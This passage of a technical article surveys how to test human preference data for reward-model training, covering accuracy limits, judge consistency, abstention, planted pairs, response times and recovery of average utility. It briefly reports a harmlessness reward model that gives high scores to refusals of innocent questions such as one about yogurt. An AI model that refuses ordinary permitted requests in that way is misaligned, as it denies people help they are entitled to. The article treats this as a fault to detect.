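The most common check is to set some comparisons aside and measure the reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the output the judge chose. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes accuracy as the main way researchers evaluate reward models. Accuracy is useful for finding models that have memorised their training data or learned very little.

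Held-out labels usually come from the same judges as the training labels, so they have the same biases. Among the judges who favoured longer summaries, a reward model that ranked the three summaries by length would predict 58% of new choices correctly, the highest accuracy possible. One that ranked them by quality would predict only 42%, so a developer who chose between the two models by accuracy would wrongly choose the one that ranked by length.

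Siththaranjan and colleagues' standard reward models showed a similar pattern. The model trained only on helpfulness labels was the most accurate on held-out helpfulness comparisons, at 72.6%, but it preferred the harmful answer on 52.4% of the trick prompts. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored only 68.2% on helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer half as often. The accuracy figure was a correct measure of helpfulness, but it didn't show how often a model would prefer harmful answers.

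Human labels can even contradict the true reward more often than they match it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examines two sets of human choices on robot-control tasks with a known true reward. The choices contradicted that reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the difference is due to chance, the judges may have been using a different standard. A reward model that predicted the first set perfectly would be wrong about the true reward on 60% of the pairs, and nobody could detect this without already knowing the true reward.

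Accuracy also depends on which outputs the test contains. During training, a language model may start to produce answers unlike any in the held-out set, and the reward model may score those inaccurately. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites research showing that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training.

### Agreement with another reward model

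A developer can also check whether a separately trained reward model prefers the same outputs as the judges. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for several open preference datasets. In four of them, the reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices. Agreement was higher for a dataset of code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to see.

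This can improve a dataset. Djuhera and colleagues combined the second model's scores with ratings of prompt quality to select examples from five datasets. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best of the five and led to better results on key benchmarks. But a disagreement between the judges and the second model doesn't show which of them is wrong. Deleting every pair on which they disagree could also delete the choices of a minority whose tastes the second model never learned.

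Comparing two reward models can expose a specific fault. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second model penalised the same refusals. The fault was easy to confirm because the question is plainly harmless.

The check fails when both models have learned the same mistake. Djuhera and colleagues' second model had also learned from a mixture of preference datasets. If the judges behind those datasets also favoured longer summaries, the two models would agree on every pair in the length example and both would be wrong. Adding a third model helps only if its errors are different, and Kohli's nine language models were worth only about two independent votes.

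### Usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much the text helps a particular kind of model predict the labels. They train one copy of the model with the text and another with a blank in its place, then compare their predictions on held-out examples. The usable information is the average improvement from having the text, measured in bits.

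The same calculation works for a single example. If the copy without the text gives the recorded label a probability of 50% and the copy with the text gives it 90%, the example has log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If the copy with the text gives it only 20%, the example has −1.32 bits, which can be a sign that the label is wrong. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar dataset had incorrect labels.

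Labels can be easy to predict from superficial features of the text. In a hate-speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT, an early language model, could use. A model could do well by spotting those words and still miss subtler abuse. Similarly, if judges pick the longer of two outputs 90% of the time, length alone provides about 0.53 bits per label. A real but subtle difference in quality that produces 60% win rates provides only 0.03 bits, so the biased dataset scores much higher on this measure.

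A developer who suspects that length influences the choices can give the model only the answers' lengths and see how much usable information remains. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the offensive words similarly, by isolating parts of the input. The length test measures how well length predicts the choices, but not whether the longer answers were better. This method also finds only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test.

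### Size, noise and variety

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed three ways to compare preference datasets: how much a reward model improves with more examples, how well it tolerates wrong labels, and how different the two outputs in each pair are. They tried these on four public datasets with language models of up to seven billion parameters.

Larger training sets often gave only small gains in held-out accuracy, and sometimes made results worse on a broader benchmark. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. The gain from extra examples measures how quickly a model learns to predict the labels, so a dataset could look very efficient just because its labels share a simple bias.

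To test how well reward models tolerate wrong labels, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected outputs at random. With 30% of the labels swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Models can stay accurate because random swaps at this rate weaken a preference without reversing it. An output that wins 70% of its comparisons would still win 58% after the swaps. The outputs' scores move closer together, but accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

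Shared errors all push in the same direction, unlike random swaps. A dataset whose judges choose the longer output 90% of the time would pass this test, since the longer output would still win 66% of the time after the swaps. A strong bias can therefore help a dataset tolerate more noise, which Shen and colleagues suggest better datasets can do.

Their third measure compares numerical representations of the two outputs in a pair and treats the pair as highly informative if the representations differ enough. Training on such pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. The measure depends only on the outputs, so reversing every label in the dataset would not change it.

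## Tests that ask the judges again or ask differently

An even split between two outputs, A and B, has at least three possible explanations. Each judge might waver, picking A one day and B the next. Half the judges might firmly prefer A while the other half firmly prefer B. Or the judges might have no preference and pick at random because the form offers only A and B.

A reward model gives two outputs equal scores whether individual judges waver between them, the judges are split into two camps, or nobody cares which is better. A developer might want to respond differently to each case. If judges waver, collecting more labels averages out the wavering. If there are two camps, the developer has to decide whose taste the score should follow. If nobody cares, the pair can be left out. The existing comparisons don't show which explanation is right, so the developer has to go back to the judges.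 True quality here means average utility, except where a test has a factually correct answer.

### Repeats and abstentions

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many people answer. They give each person a lean, which is the probability that the person picks A minus the probability that they pick B. It is 1 for someone who always picks A, −1 for someone who always picks B, and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Three numbers then describe how a population responds to a pair:

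- μ is the average lean, and the win rate is (1 + μ)/2.
- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance of the lean between people.
- α is missing preference, the share of answers that would be neither A nor B if the form allowed it.

Forced choices reveal only μ. Missing preference (α) and persistent disagreement (τ) can take any nonnegative values with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, if A wins 60% of the time, μ is 0.2, so persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96 and missing preference from 0 to 80%.

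Two changes to the questions recover the missing numbers. The developer can ask the same person twice, and can let people abstain:

| | Forced choice | Same person asked twice | Form with an abstain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | Even split | Answers differ half the time | Half pick A, half pick B |
| Two firm camps | Even split | Answers never differ | Half pick A, half pick B |
| Nobody has a preference | Even split | Answers differ half the time | Everyone abstains |

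Repeats alone can't separate wavering from missing preference, and an abstain option alone can't separate wavering from two camps. A developer needs both.

Persistent disagreement follows from a simple formula:

τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves).

To see why, we can count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. Two answers differ when their product is −1, so the rate of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different people. For one person asked twice, it is the average squared lean, which equals μ² + τ. The rate of disagreement is therefore τ/2 higher between two people than for one person asked twice.

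If different people disagree 50% of the time and the same person disagrees with themselves 10% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. The maximum is 1, so most of this disagreement is between people with stable differences. It could come from two equal camps whose members each pick their favourite about 95% of the time, or from a population in which 80% of people never change their answer and 20% toss a coin. Telling these apart would take at least four answers per person.

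Even a perfect measurement of τ doesn't show which output has the higher average utility, because it doesn't show how much each camp cares.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent and have the same probability of favouring a given output. Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people with no preference choose either output with equal probability, which is the most favourable case for forced choices. If instead 40% of people have no preference and pick the longer output, it wins 70% of the time even though the other 60% are evenly split.

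Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. They simulated pairs with matching win rates but different causes of disagreement, and gave the method 512 ordinary labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstain option. Ordinary labels alone did little better than chance at identifying the cause, and only the combination of labels, repeats and abstain answers reliably identified all three causes. Because the simulated judges fit the theory's assumptions, the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real judges behave the same way.

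### What happens when people answer twice

Some of the best data on repeated choices come from outside AI training. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In their second study, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session.

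One of these split the answers almost evenly, 52.9% to 47.1%. One patient would gain ten years of life and had an elderly dependant, while the other would gain twenty years but was obese and had waited less time. On average, each person gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, that figure would have been about 59% over 20 repetitions, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance. A rough calculation from the average and spread of these individual rates suggests that two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time. That would put persistent disagreement at around 0.6, closer to what we would see if two groups held fixed, opposite views than if everyone were undecided.

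Choices between AI outputs may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that used personal information about them with answers that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but chance could easily produce that gap in a sample this small. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study can't measure the disagreement between people that the formula requires.

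Asking judges the same question twice also helps estimate how accurate any reward model can be. If people repeat their own choice 74% of the time, and their two choices are independent, no model can predict more than about 85% of their choices. A developer who sees 73% accuracy on held-out comparisons should compare it with that limit instead of 100%.

However, not every change of answer is noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to make choices about kidney allocation over three to five sessions. People changed their answers to repeated questions about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some participants seemed to settle on fewer considerations as the sessions went on, while others seemed to change at random. The formula counts both as wavering. But if true quality means what people would judge after careful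 reflection, someone who changed their mind after thinking harder may have given a better answer the second time.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar happens when people rate AI outputs, and that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

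The study looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, where people from many countries rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. It used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to find similar prompts rated by the same person. Two ratings counted as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

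Both percentages probably overstate the problem. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the chatbot's responses weren't identical, so one may have deserved a higher rating. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought four of those pairs differed in harmfulness. The 35.7% includes about 106 people whose ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. Under a stricter count that leaves out expected differences, 78 of the 673 cases (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent.

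Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases (57%) reflected no real preference. Another 14 seemed to be opinions formed on the spot, four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

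The 57% figure applies only to the 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the ratings were inconsistent. It isn't an estimate for all ratings, since it leaves out people who gave the same rating twice. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to care about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges in the "no real preference" group, largely because they couldn't imagine one.

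Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent half of annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out.

The 18.6% is hard to interpret because it could have been calculated in two ways. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators judged, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or both counts combined, 28 out of about 150. If the second calculation is right, removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Choosing half the annotators at random would probably have changed some verdicts too.

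The measure of consistency used for this result is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one type of harm with how much they vary overall, so a careful judge who separates mild from serious examples of the same harm could count as inconsistent. It is therefore unclear whether the filtered verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say they haven't tested whether filtering improves a reward model.

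It is also uncertain how far these results apply to pairwise choices. Someone who rates A at 60 one day and 80 the next, and B at 30 both times, has inconsistent ratings but always prefers A.

### Letting people say they can't choose

An abstain option can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" to a question dramatically shifted the distribution of answers. Workers who are paid the same for every answer may also abstain to avoid reading. Developers can watch for people who abstain unusually often, but punishing them would bring back the forced choices that the option was meant to prevent.

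Judges may abstain out of indifference or inner conflict, which Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to prefer either, while someone deciding between their mother and 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides. If forced to choose, both may answer arbitrarily, and a standard model would give the options nearly equal scores in each case. A developer could ignore the first case, but the second reveals something about the person's values.

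In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forcing undecided people to choose made their preferences harder to learn, by a lot on some measures and a little on others. Letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single option covered both conflict and indifference. Such an answer is informative because it shows that the reasons on each side are either balanced or weak. With real judges, the benefit would depend on whether they recognise and report their indecision reliably.

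Flanigan and Si also describe preferences that cannot be revealed by repeating a comparison or letting judges abstain. Some people care about a system's overall pattern of decisions, such as whether it treats groups equally. For example, a user might want a chatbot to criticise rival political parties equally often, but they cannot express this in a single comparison of two answers. The most extreme preferences of this kind are undetectable in pairwise choices.

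Researchers can also ask judges whether each output is acceptable, instead of which is better. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. One of their examples is when Malaysia became independent. Some people might accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A forced choice would make one answer look worse without showing that people would accept both.

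The 79% figure shows that people were often willing to accept more than one answer, but not that they had coherent reasons for doing so. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved responses. The written reasons that Chua and colleagues collected are better evidence of coherence.

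Asking judges whether each summary is acceptable also provides information that comparisons lack. Judges can split evenly between two excellent summaries or between two useless ones, but only the excellent ones will get high acceptance rates.

### Changing the wording or the order

If people's answers change when the developer rewords a question without changing its meaning, the wording is influencing the results. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing answers to "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" They warn against accidentally adding a requirement, for example by changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete".

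In their PluriHarms analysis, they reworded the prompts instead of the question. They thought three of the seven prompt pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

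For pooled data, it matters whether rewording shifts people's ratings in the same direction. On a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average moved only from 48.2 to 49.3 because the changes mostly cancelled out. On the reactor pair, more of the change was downward, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests.

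Swapping the order of two outputs tests whether people favour a position. Suppose A wins 65% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. A's log-odds of winning are then 0.62 and −0.20. Their average, 0.21, is A's advantage without the effect of position, and half the difference between them, 0.41, is the advantage of coming first. A developer would have overestimated A's lead by always showing it first, or thought B was better by always showing A second.

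The order of the options can affect people's judgments more when they listen than when they read. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares ratings of the same content as text and as audio, and reports that listeners tend to favour whichever version they heard last. It recommends collecting graded ratings for audio, because an A-or-B answer can't be corrected for order afterwards. Randomising the order stops it from favouring one output in the pooled choices, but the labels still contain noise from people who responded mainly to position.

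Swapping is particularly important for repeats. If everyone always picks the output on the left, and a computer randomly decides which output each person sees there, the pooled result is an even split. If each person then sees the same arrangement twice, nobody changes their answer, and the formula gives τ = 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1, as if there were two firm camps. If the developer swaps the outputs the second time, everyone changes their answer and the formula gives −1. A variance can't be negative, so the developer knows that something other than preference is driving the choices.

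*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rate some of the pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order. No new rating differed from the original by more than one point. This is good evidence against a strong habit of favoring one position, although a one-point change could still reverse a choice between two similar outputs.

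### Pairs with known answers

All these tests would miss an error that everyone makes consistently. If every judge fails to notice that a lease summary leaves out the penalty, they will repeat their choices and see no reason to abstain. Planted pairs can catch this error because the developer knows the right answer.

The simplest planted pairs check whether people are paying attention. In the kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues included a patient whose transplant would shorten their life, and discarded a person's answers from any session in which they failed such a check. An AI developer could include a reply that only repeats the user's question. Someone guessing between two options would pass one check half the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time.

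Another check is to show annotators two identical responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included some of these pairs to see whether annotators would recognise that the responses were the same. When annotators have to choose one, identical pairs can also reveal a habit of favouring one position, because the responses differ only in where they appear.

Easy checks catch careless judges but don't show whether careful judges notice subtle problems. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among judges who pass attention checks. To measure how well judges notice a particular flaw, a developer needs to plant that flaw, for example by removing the penalty clause from an accurate lease summary.

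Planted pairs can also separate attention from bias. Suppose the accurate summary wins 70% of comparisons when it is the longer one and 45% when it is the shorter one. The average of the two log-odds, 0.32, measures the effect of the missing clause, and half their difference, 0.52, measures the effect of length. These judges notice the missing clause, but length affects them more, so they choose the faulty summary 55% of the time when it is longer.

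The main limitation is that planted pairs must resemble real ones. A clause that a developer deletes may be easier to spot than an error that a language model makes on its own, and workers who recognise a test may take more care with it. Developers also can't plant a flaw they don't know about, or a right answer to a question of taste.

### People who read the criterion differently

Attentive, consistent judges can still disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person might take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could give the same answer every time, so the formula would count their differences as persistent disagreement, and a developer might wrongly conclude that users want different things.

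Suppose half the judges think a helpful lease summary is a complete one, and half think it is one that is easy to read. Summary A is complete and summary B is easy to read, so the judges split evenly and give the same answers each time they are asked. The developer could then ask which summary covers more of the lease and which is easier to read. If everyone picks A for coverage and B for ease, they agree on how the summaries differ. Next, the developer could tell all the judges that "helpful" means helping a tenant avoid unexpected costs. If the disagreement disappears, it came from different understandings of "helpful". If it remains, the judges may disagree about which summary would help a tenant more.

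A developer should fix the question if judges disagree because it is unclear, but might train separate reward models for groups whose tastes differ. The developer still has to choose a meaning of "helpful" based on what the reward model is for, because the judges' answers don't determine it.

Survey researchers test for this problem with a statistical method called differential item functioning. They match people from different groups who answer most related questions similarly, then check whether those people answer one question differently. If they do, the groups may be reading that question differently. The test needs several related questions per person, which ordinary preference datasets rarely have. Interviewing 10 or 20 judges about how they reached their answers is less formal but can reveal readings that the developer hadn't considered.

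Some criteria are probably easier to misread than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators' ratings of the form of responses correlated at 0.69 with one another's, but their ratings of meaning correlated at only 0.45. When annotators rated the same pair again, their ratings stayed within a point, so random inconsistency probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. They may have understood "meaning" differently or found it harder to judge.

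### Judges whose state changes

The same person may also judge differently when tired or upset. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could change which AI answers people prefer. Most public evidence about stress in this kind of work comes from people who label harmful content, not people who compare answers. But some workers may do both jobs, so stress from one could carry over to the other.

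Pooling would not remove a shared reaction to stress, just as it would not remove a shared taste for longer answers. Suppose rested judges split evenly between a measured answer and a warmly reassuring one, but stressed judges choose the reassuring answer 69% of the time. If judges make 60% of their comparisons under stress, they choose the reassuring answer 61% of the time overall.

A developer can test for the problem by repeating some pairs under different conditions, such as before and after a shift spent labelling disturbing content, and randomly choosing which workers do that shift first. Repeating a pair within one shift wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge is likely to be in the same state both times. The developer needs to know who gave each answer, when they gave it, and what work they had done beforehand.

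Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot audit that looks for unusually intense emotional validation in the answers of publicly available models. The audit could show whether a model has this style, but not whether stressed judges caused it, because judges who like reassurance even when rested could produce the same style.

### Cost and memory

Asking people to answer some questions twice can add little to the cost of a study. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250.

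Repeating 500 questions across all workers is enough to measure a dataset's average consistency, but 20 repeats from one worker are too few to judge that person precisely. If workers change their answers 10% of the time, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 500 repeats and about 7 with 20.

Measuring persistent disagreement costs slightly more, because different people must also judge the same pair. A developer could choose 500 pairs that already have one label, then ask the original judge and one other person to label each pair. At 50 cents each, the extra 1,000 labels would cost $500. With the 50% and 10% rates from the earlier example, the estimate of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Because the estimate is an average over the 500 pairs, it wouldn't show which pairs divided people most.

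Getting a reliable answer about a single pair takes much more data. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove can require more than 15,000 repeats and 60,000 ordinary labels for one pair, although far fewer were enough in their simulations. Comparing types of task, such as poems and coding questions, makes more sense than diagnosing every pair.

The more serious objection is that people may remember their earlier answers. Suppose everyone wavers, so two independent answers would differ half the time, but people remember and repeat their first answer 40% of the time. Their answers then differ only 30% of the time, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.4 when the true value is zero. Showing earlier verdicts causes a similar error, because someone who copies the same verdict twice appears to hold a firm opinion. The form should therefore hide all earlier verdicts.

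Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats, and preferably showing the repeats in a separate session. The kidney studies also changed the order of the patients and their characteristics to make repeats harder to recognise. Disguising repeats is more difficult with AI outputs, because people can still recognise a memorable sentence when the outputs swap sides of the screen, and rewriting it might change which output they prefer.

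A longer delay makes people less likely to remember their first answer but gives them more time to change their minds. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, models fitted to one person's choices in different sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew. Fading memory and changing preferences could both contribute. A developer can randomly vary the delay and, after the second answer, ask whether the person recognised the pair. If, at the same delay and on similar pairs, people who recognised the pair were much more consistent than people who didn't, memory is probably making their preferences look firmer than they are.

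## Extra information that recovers the average ranking

True quality here means average utility, in the units that the Bradley–Terry model uses for everyone. For errors that all judges share, it means the verdict those judges would reach after careful thought. A pooled win rate averages people's chances of picking an output, but average utility also depends on how strongly each person feels. To recover average utility, a developer has to collect data that reveals strength of preference or assume something about how tastes are distributed.

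### Asking the same person several times

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) consider a developer who wants to rank AI models by average utility. The developer samples many contexts, each consisting of one user and one task, and asks for several independent comparisons of the same two models in each. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. A smaller Δ makes the full ranking harder to get right.

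Repeats help because firm preferences produce consistent answers. Take two populations that both split evenly between outputs A and B. In one, 55.9% favour A by 2 units and 44.1% favour B by 4, so B is better on average. The other is the same with A and B swapped. Asking everyone twice doesn't separate them, since A wins both times for 43.4% of people in either population. Asking three times does:

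| Result of three answers | If B is better on average | If A is better on average |
|---|---|---|
| A wins 3–0 | 38.2% | 41.9% |
| A wins 2–1 | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| B wins 2–1 | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| B wins 3–0 | 41.9% | 38.2% |

The better output gets more clean sweeps because its supporters are fewer but firmer.

The general argument uses a series. If p is someone's chance of picking A, their gap is

log(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

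Here pᵏ is the chance that A wins k times in a row, so a developer with d answers from each person can estimate the average of the first d terms. One answer per person gives only the first term. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needed grows only as log(1/Δ), and halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. For any d, they construct two populations whose answers look identical over d repeats but whose average rankings are opposite, so sampling more people doesn't help distinguish them.

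In the 60/40 example, where B leads by 0.4 on average but A wins 53.6% of comparisons, the first eleven terms add up to a lead for A. A method that adds up the terms needs twelve answers from each person to put B ahead.

A more obvious method does much worse. It estimates each person's gap from their answers, caps the estimate at the largest possible gap, and averages the results. A true gap at the cap can be underestimated but never overestimated, which biases the average enough that the method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

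Aiyer and Shao's least demanding method asks each person a random number of questions. Few people are asked many questions, so the method gives extra weight to the later terms of its estimate. The average number of questions per person stays the same however small Δ is, but it depends on β, which sets how strongly a difference in utility affects a choice. In the version that doesn't require knowing Δ in advance, the average must exceed 1 + e^β, which is 3.7 at β = 1 but about 100 at β = 4.6, the value that Gölz and colleagues suggest for real judges.

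The experiments used β = 1. For one of them, Aiyer and Shao sorted prompts from about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes into 30 clusters, fitted scores for each cluster, and turned the scores of five language models into utilities with Δ = 0.005. They simulated the repeated answers rather than collecting them from real voters. With the real mix of prompts, three of the four methods needed only one comparison per context. When the researchers reweighted the clusters to make the problem as hard as possible for the capped method, that method needed 96 comparisons per context, while the random method needed 1.8 on average and never more than 4.

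These results are weak evidence of how many repeats real voters would need. At β = 1, the S-shaped curve is nearly straight over the whole range of utilities, so pooling does little harm. Recovering the ranking with few repeats can also still take many people. On the hard mix, with 32 answers per context, the most successful method recovered the full ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts, and in nearly all of them with a million.

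Real users rarely give even a few answers. Aiyer and Shao cite an early Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were on different prompts. Memory is also an obstacle. If everyone in the 60/40 example remembered their first answer and repeated it, every user's answers would be a sweep for A or B. A would get 53.6% of the sweeps however many times the question was repeated, so B would never move ahead.

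### Timing the choice

A website can record how long each choice takes without asking anyone an extra question. In the drift-diffusion model of choice, a stronger preference makes a person's evidence reach the decision threshold sooner. With threshold b and utility difference v, the average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv).

Suppose everyone in the 60/40 example has a threshold of 1. The majority's utility difference is then 1 in A's favour and the minority's is 2 in B's favour, which gives average times of 0.76 and 0.48. People who pick B therefore take about 31% less time than people who pick A. If everyone instead preferred A very slightly, the win rate could still be 53.6%, but both choices would take equally long.

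Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate of average utility. They count each choice of A as positive and each choice of B as negative, multiply each by a weight that is larger for faster choices, and take the average. With a threshold of 1, a choice that takes 0.25 units of time gets a weight of 3, one that takes 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one that takes 2 gets almost none. They prove that the average is correct for any distribution of tastes, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The developer can infer the threshold from how often people answer very fast, since such answers are rarer when the threshold is high.

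The method's weak point is its assumption that everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differ, the estimate settles on the lowest one in the population, so a few hasty people can determine it. Suppose the minority in the example is twice as cautious as the majority, with a threshold of 2. A's average lead is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B is still ahead. But the minority now answers slowly, and the method gives their answers the low weights that suit weak preferences. By a rough calculation, it would report that A leads by about 0.4.

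Reading time causes a similar problem. Comparing two long answers can take a minute, even though the decision itself may take only a few seconds. Even a reading time that is the same for everyone makes the basic estimate of the threshold grow without limit as data accumulate. Echenique and colleagues give a corrected version that estimates this fixed delay and subtracts it, but they leave delays that vary from person to person to future work. For outputs that take longer to read, they suggest treating length as another feature that affects the strength of preference. That seems doubtful, because such a feature pushes people towards one output, whereas a long text delays the choice whichever output they pick. It would be safer to measure reading time and decision time separately. It would also be safer to estimate a separate threshold for each type of task or group of annotators, which Echenique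 and colleagues recommend.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the method's error kept falling with more data while the standard fit's error levelled off. The real-data test used 13,793 choices in which 98 people picked either a smaller sum of money today or a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate was roughly 4 degrees from the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for the standard fit. The gain was modest, and the test covered only short questions about money. The individual fits also came from choices alone, so they couldn't show whether the method had treated caution as indifference.

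*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on a weaker assumption, that each annotator chooses faster when their own preference is stronger. The method sorts each annotator's choices by speed, without comparing speeds between annotators, and trains the reward model to give the faster choices larger score gaps. With simulated response times, it matched the standard fit using 61–83% as much data.

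Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers, and it did poorly. The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between response speed and strength of preference. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better, raising accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers an output. If 60% mildly prefer one output and 40% strongly prefer the other, the pair looks like a weak preference by this measure, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the method recovers average utility.

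### Knowing who answered

If a developer knows which group each person belongs to, they can recover the average ranking in the 60/40 example. They can estimate the gap between A and B in each group from that group's win rate, then average the two gaps, weighted by group size. This gives B its true lead of 0.4. With 1,000 choices from each group, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.11.

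Shirali and colleagues show that even less information helps. A developer only needs to know which choices came from the same person. Let J₁ be the chance that a random person picks A in two separate comparisons with B, and J₂ the chance that they pick A and then B. J₁ + J₂ is A's win rate, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance in people's chances of picking A. The developer can convert this into an estimate of how much the gaps vary, which can't be estimated from anonymous choices, and use it to correct the win rate. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because a model trained on linked choices about different prompts can predict J₁ and J₂. The correction is approximate. In the 60/40 example, it puts B ahead, but by 1.4 instead of 0.4.

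Suppose a developer goes to the other extreme and has one person of every type judge every pair. Shirali and colleagues find a way to train the language model directly on such data, without a reward model, that converges to the right answer. It uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. This works because, when people choose independently, the chance that everyone picks A divided by the chance that everyone picks B is

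σ(d₁)σ(d₂)… / σ(−d₁)σ(−d₂)… = exp(d₁ + d₂ + …).

The log-odds among unanimous panels therefore equal the sum of the gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types.

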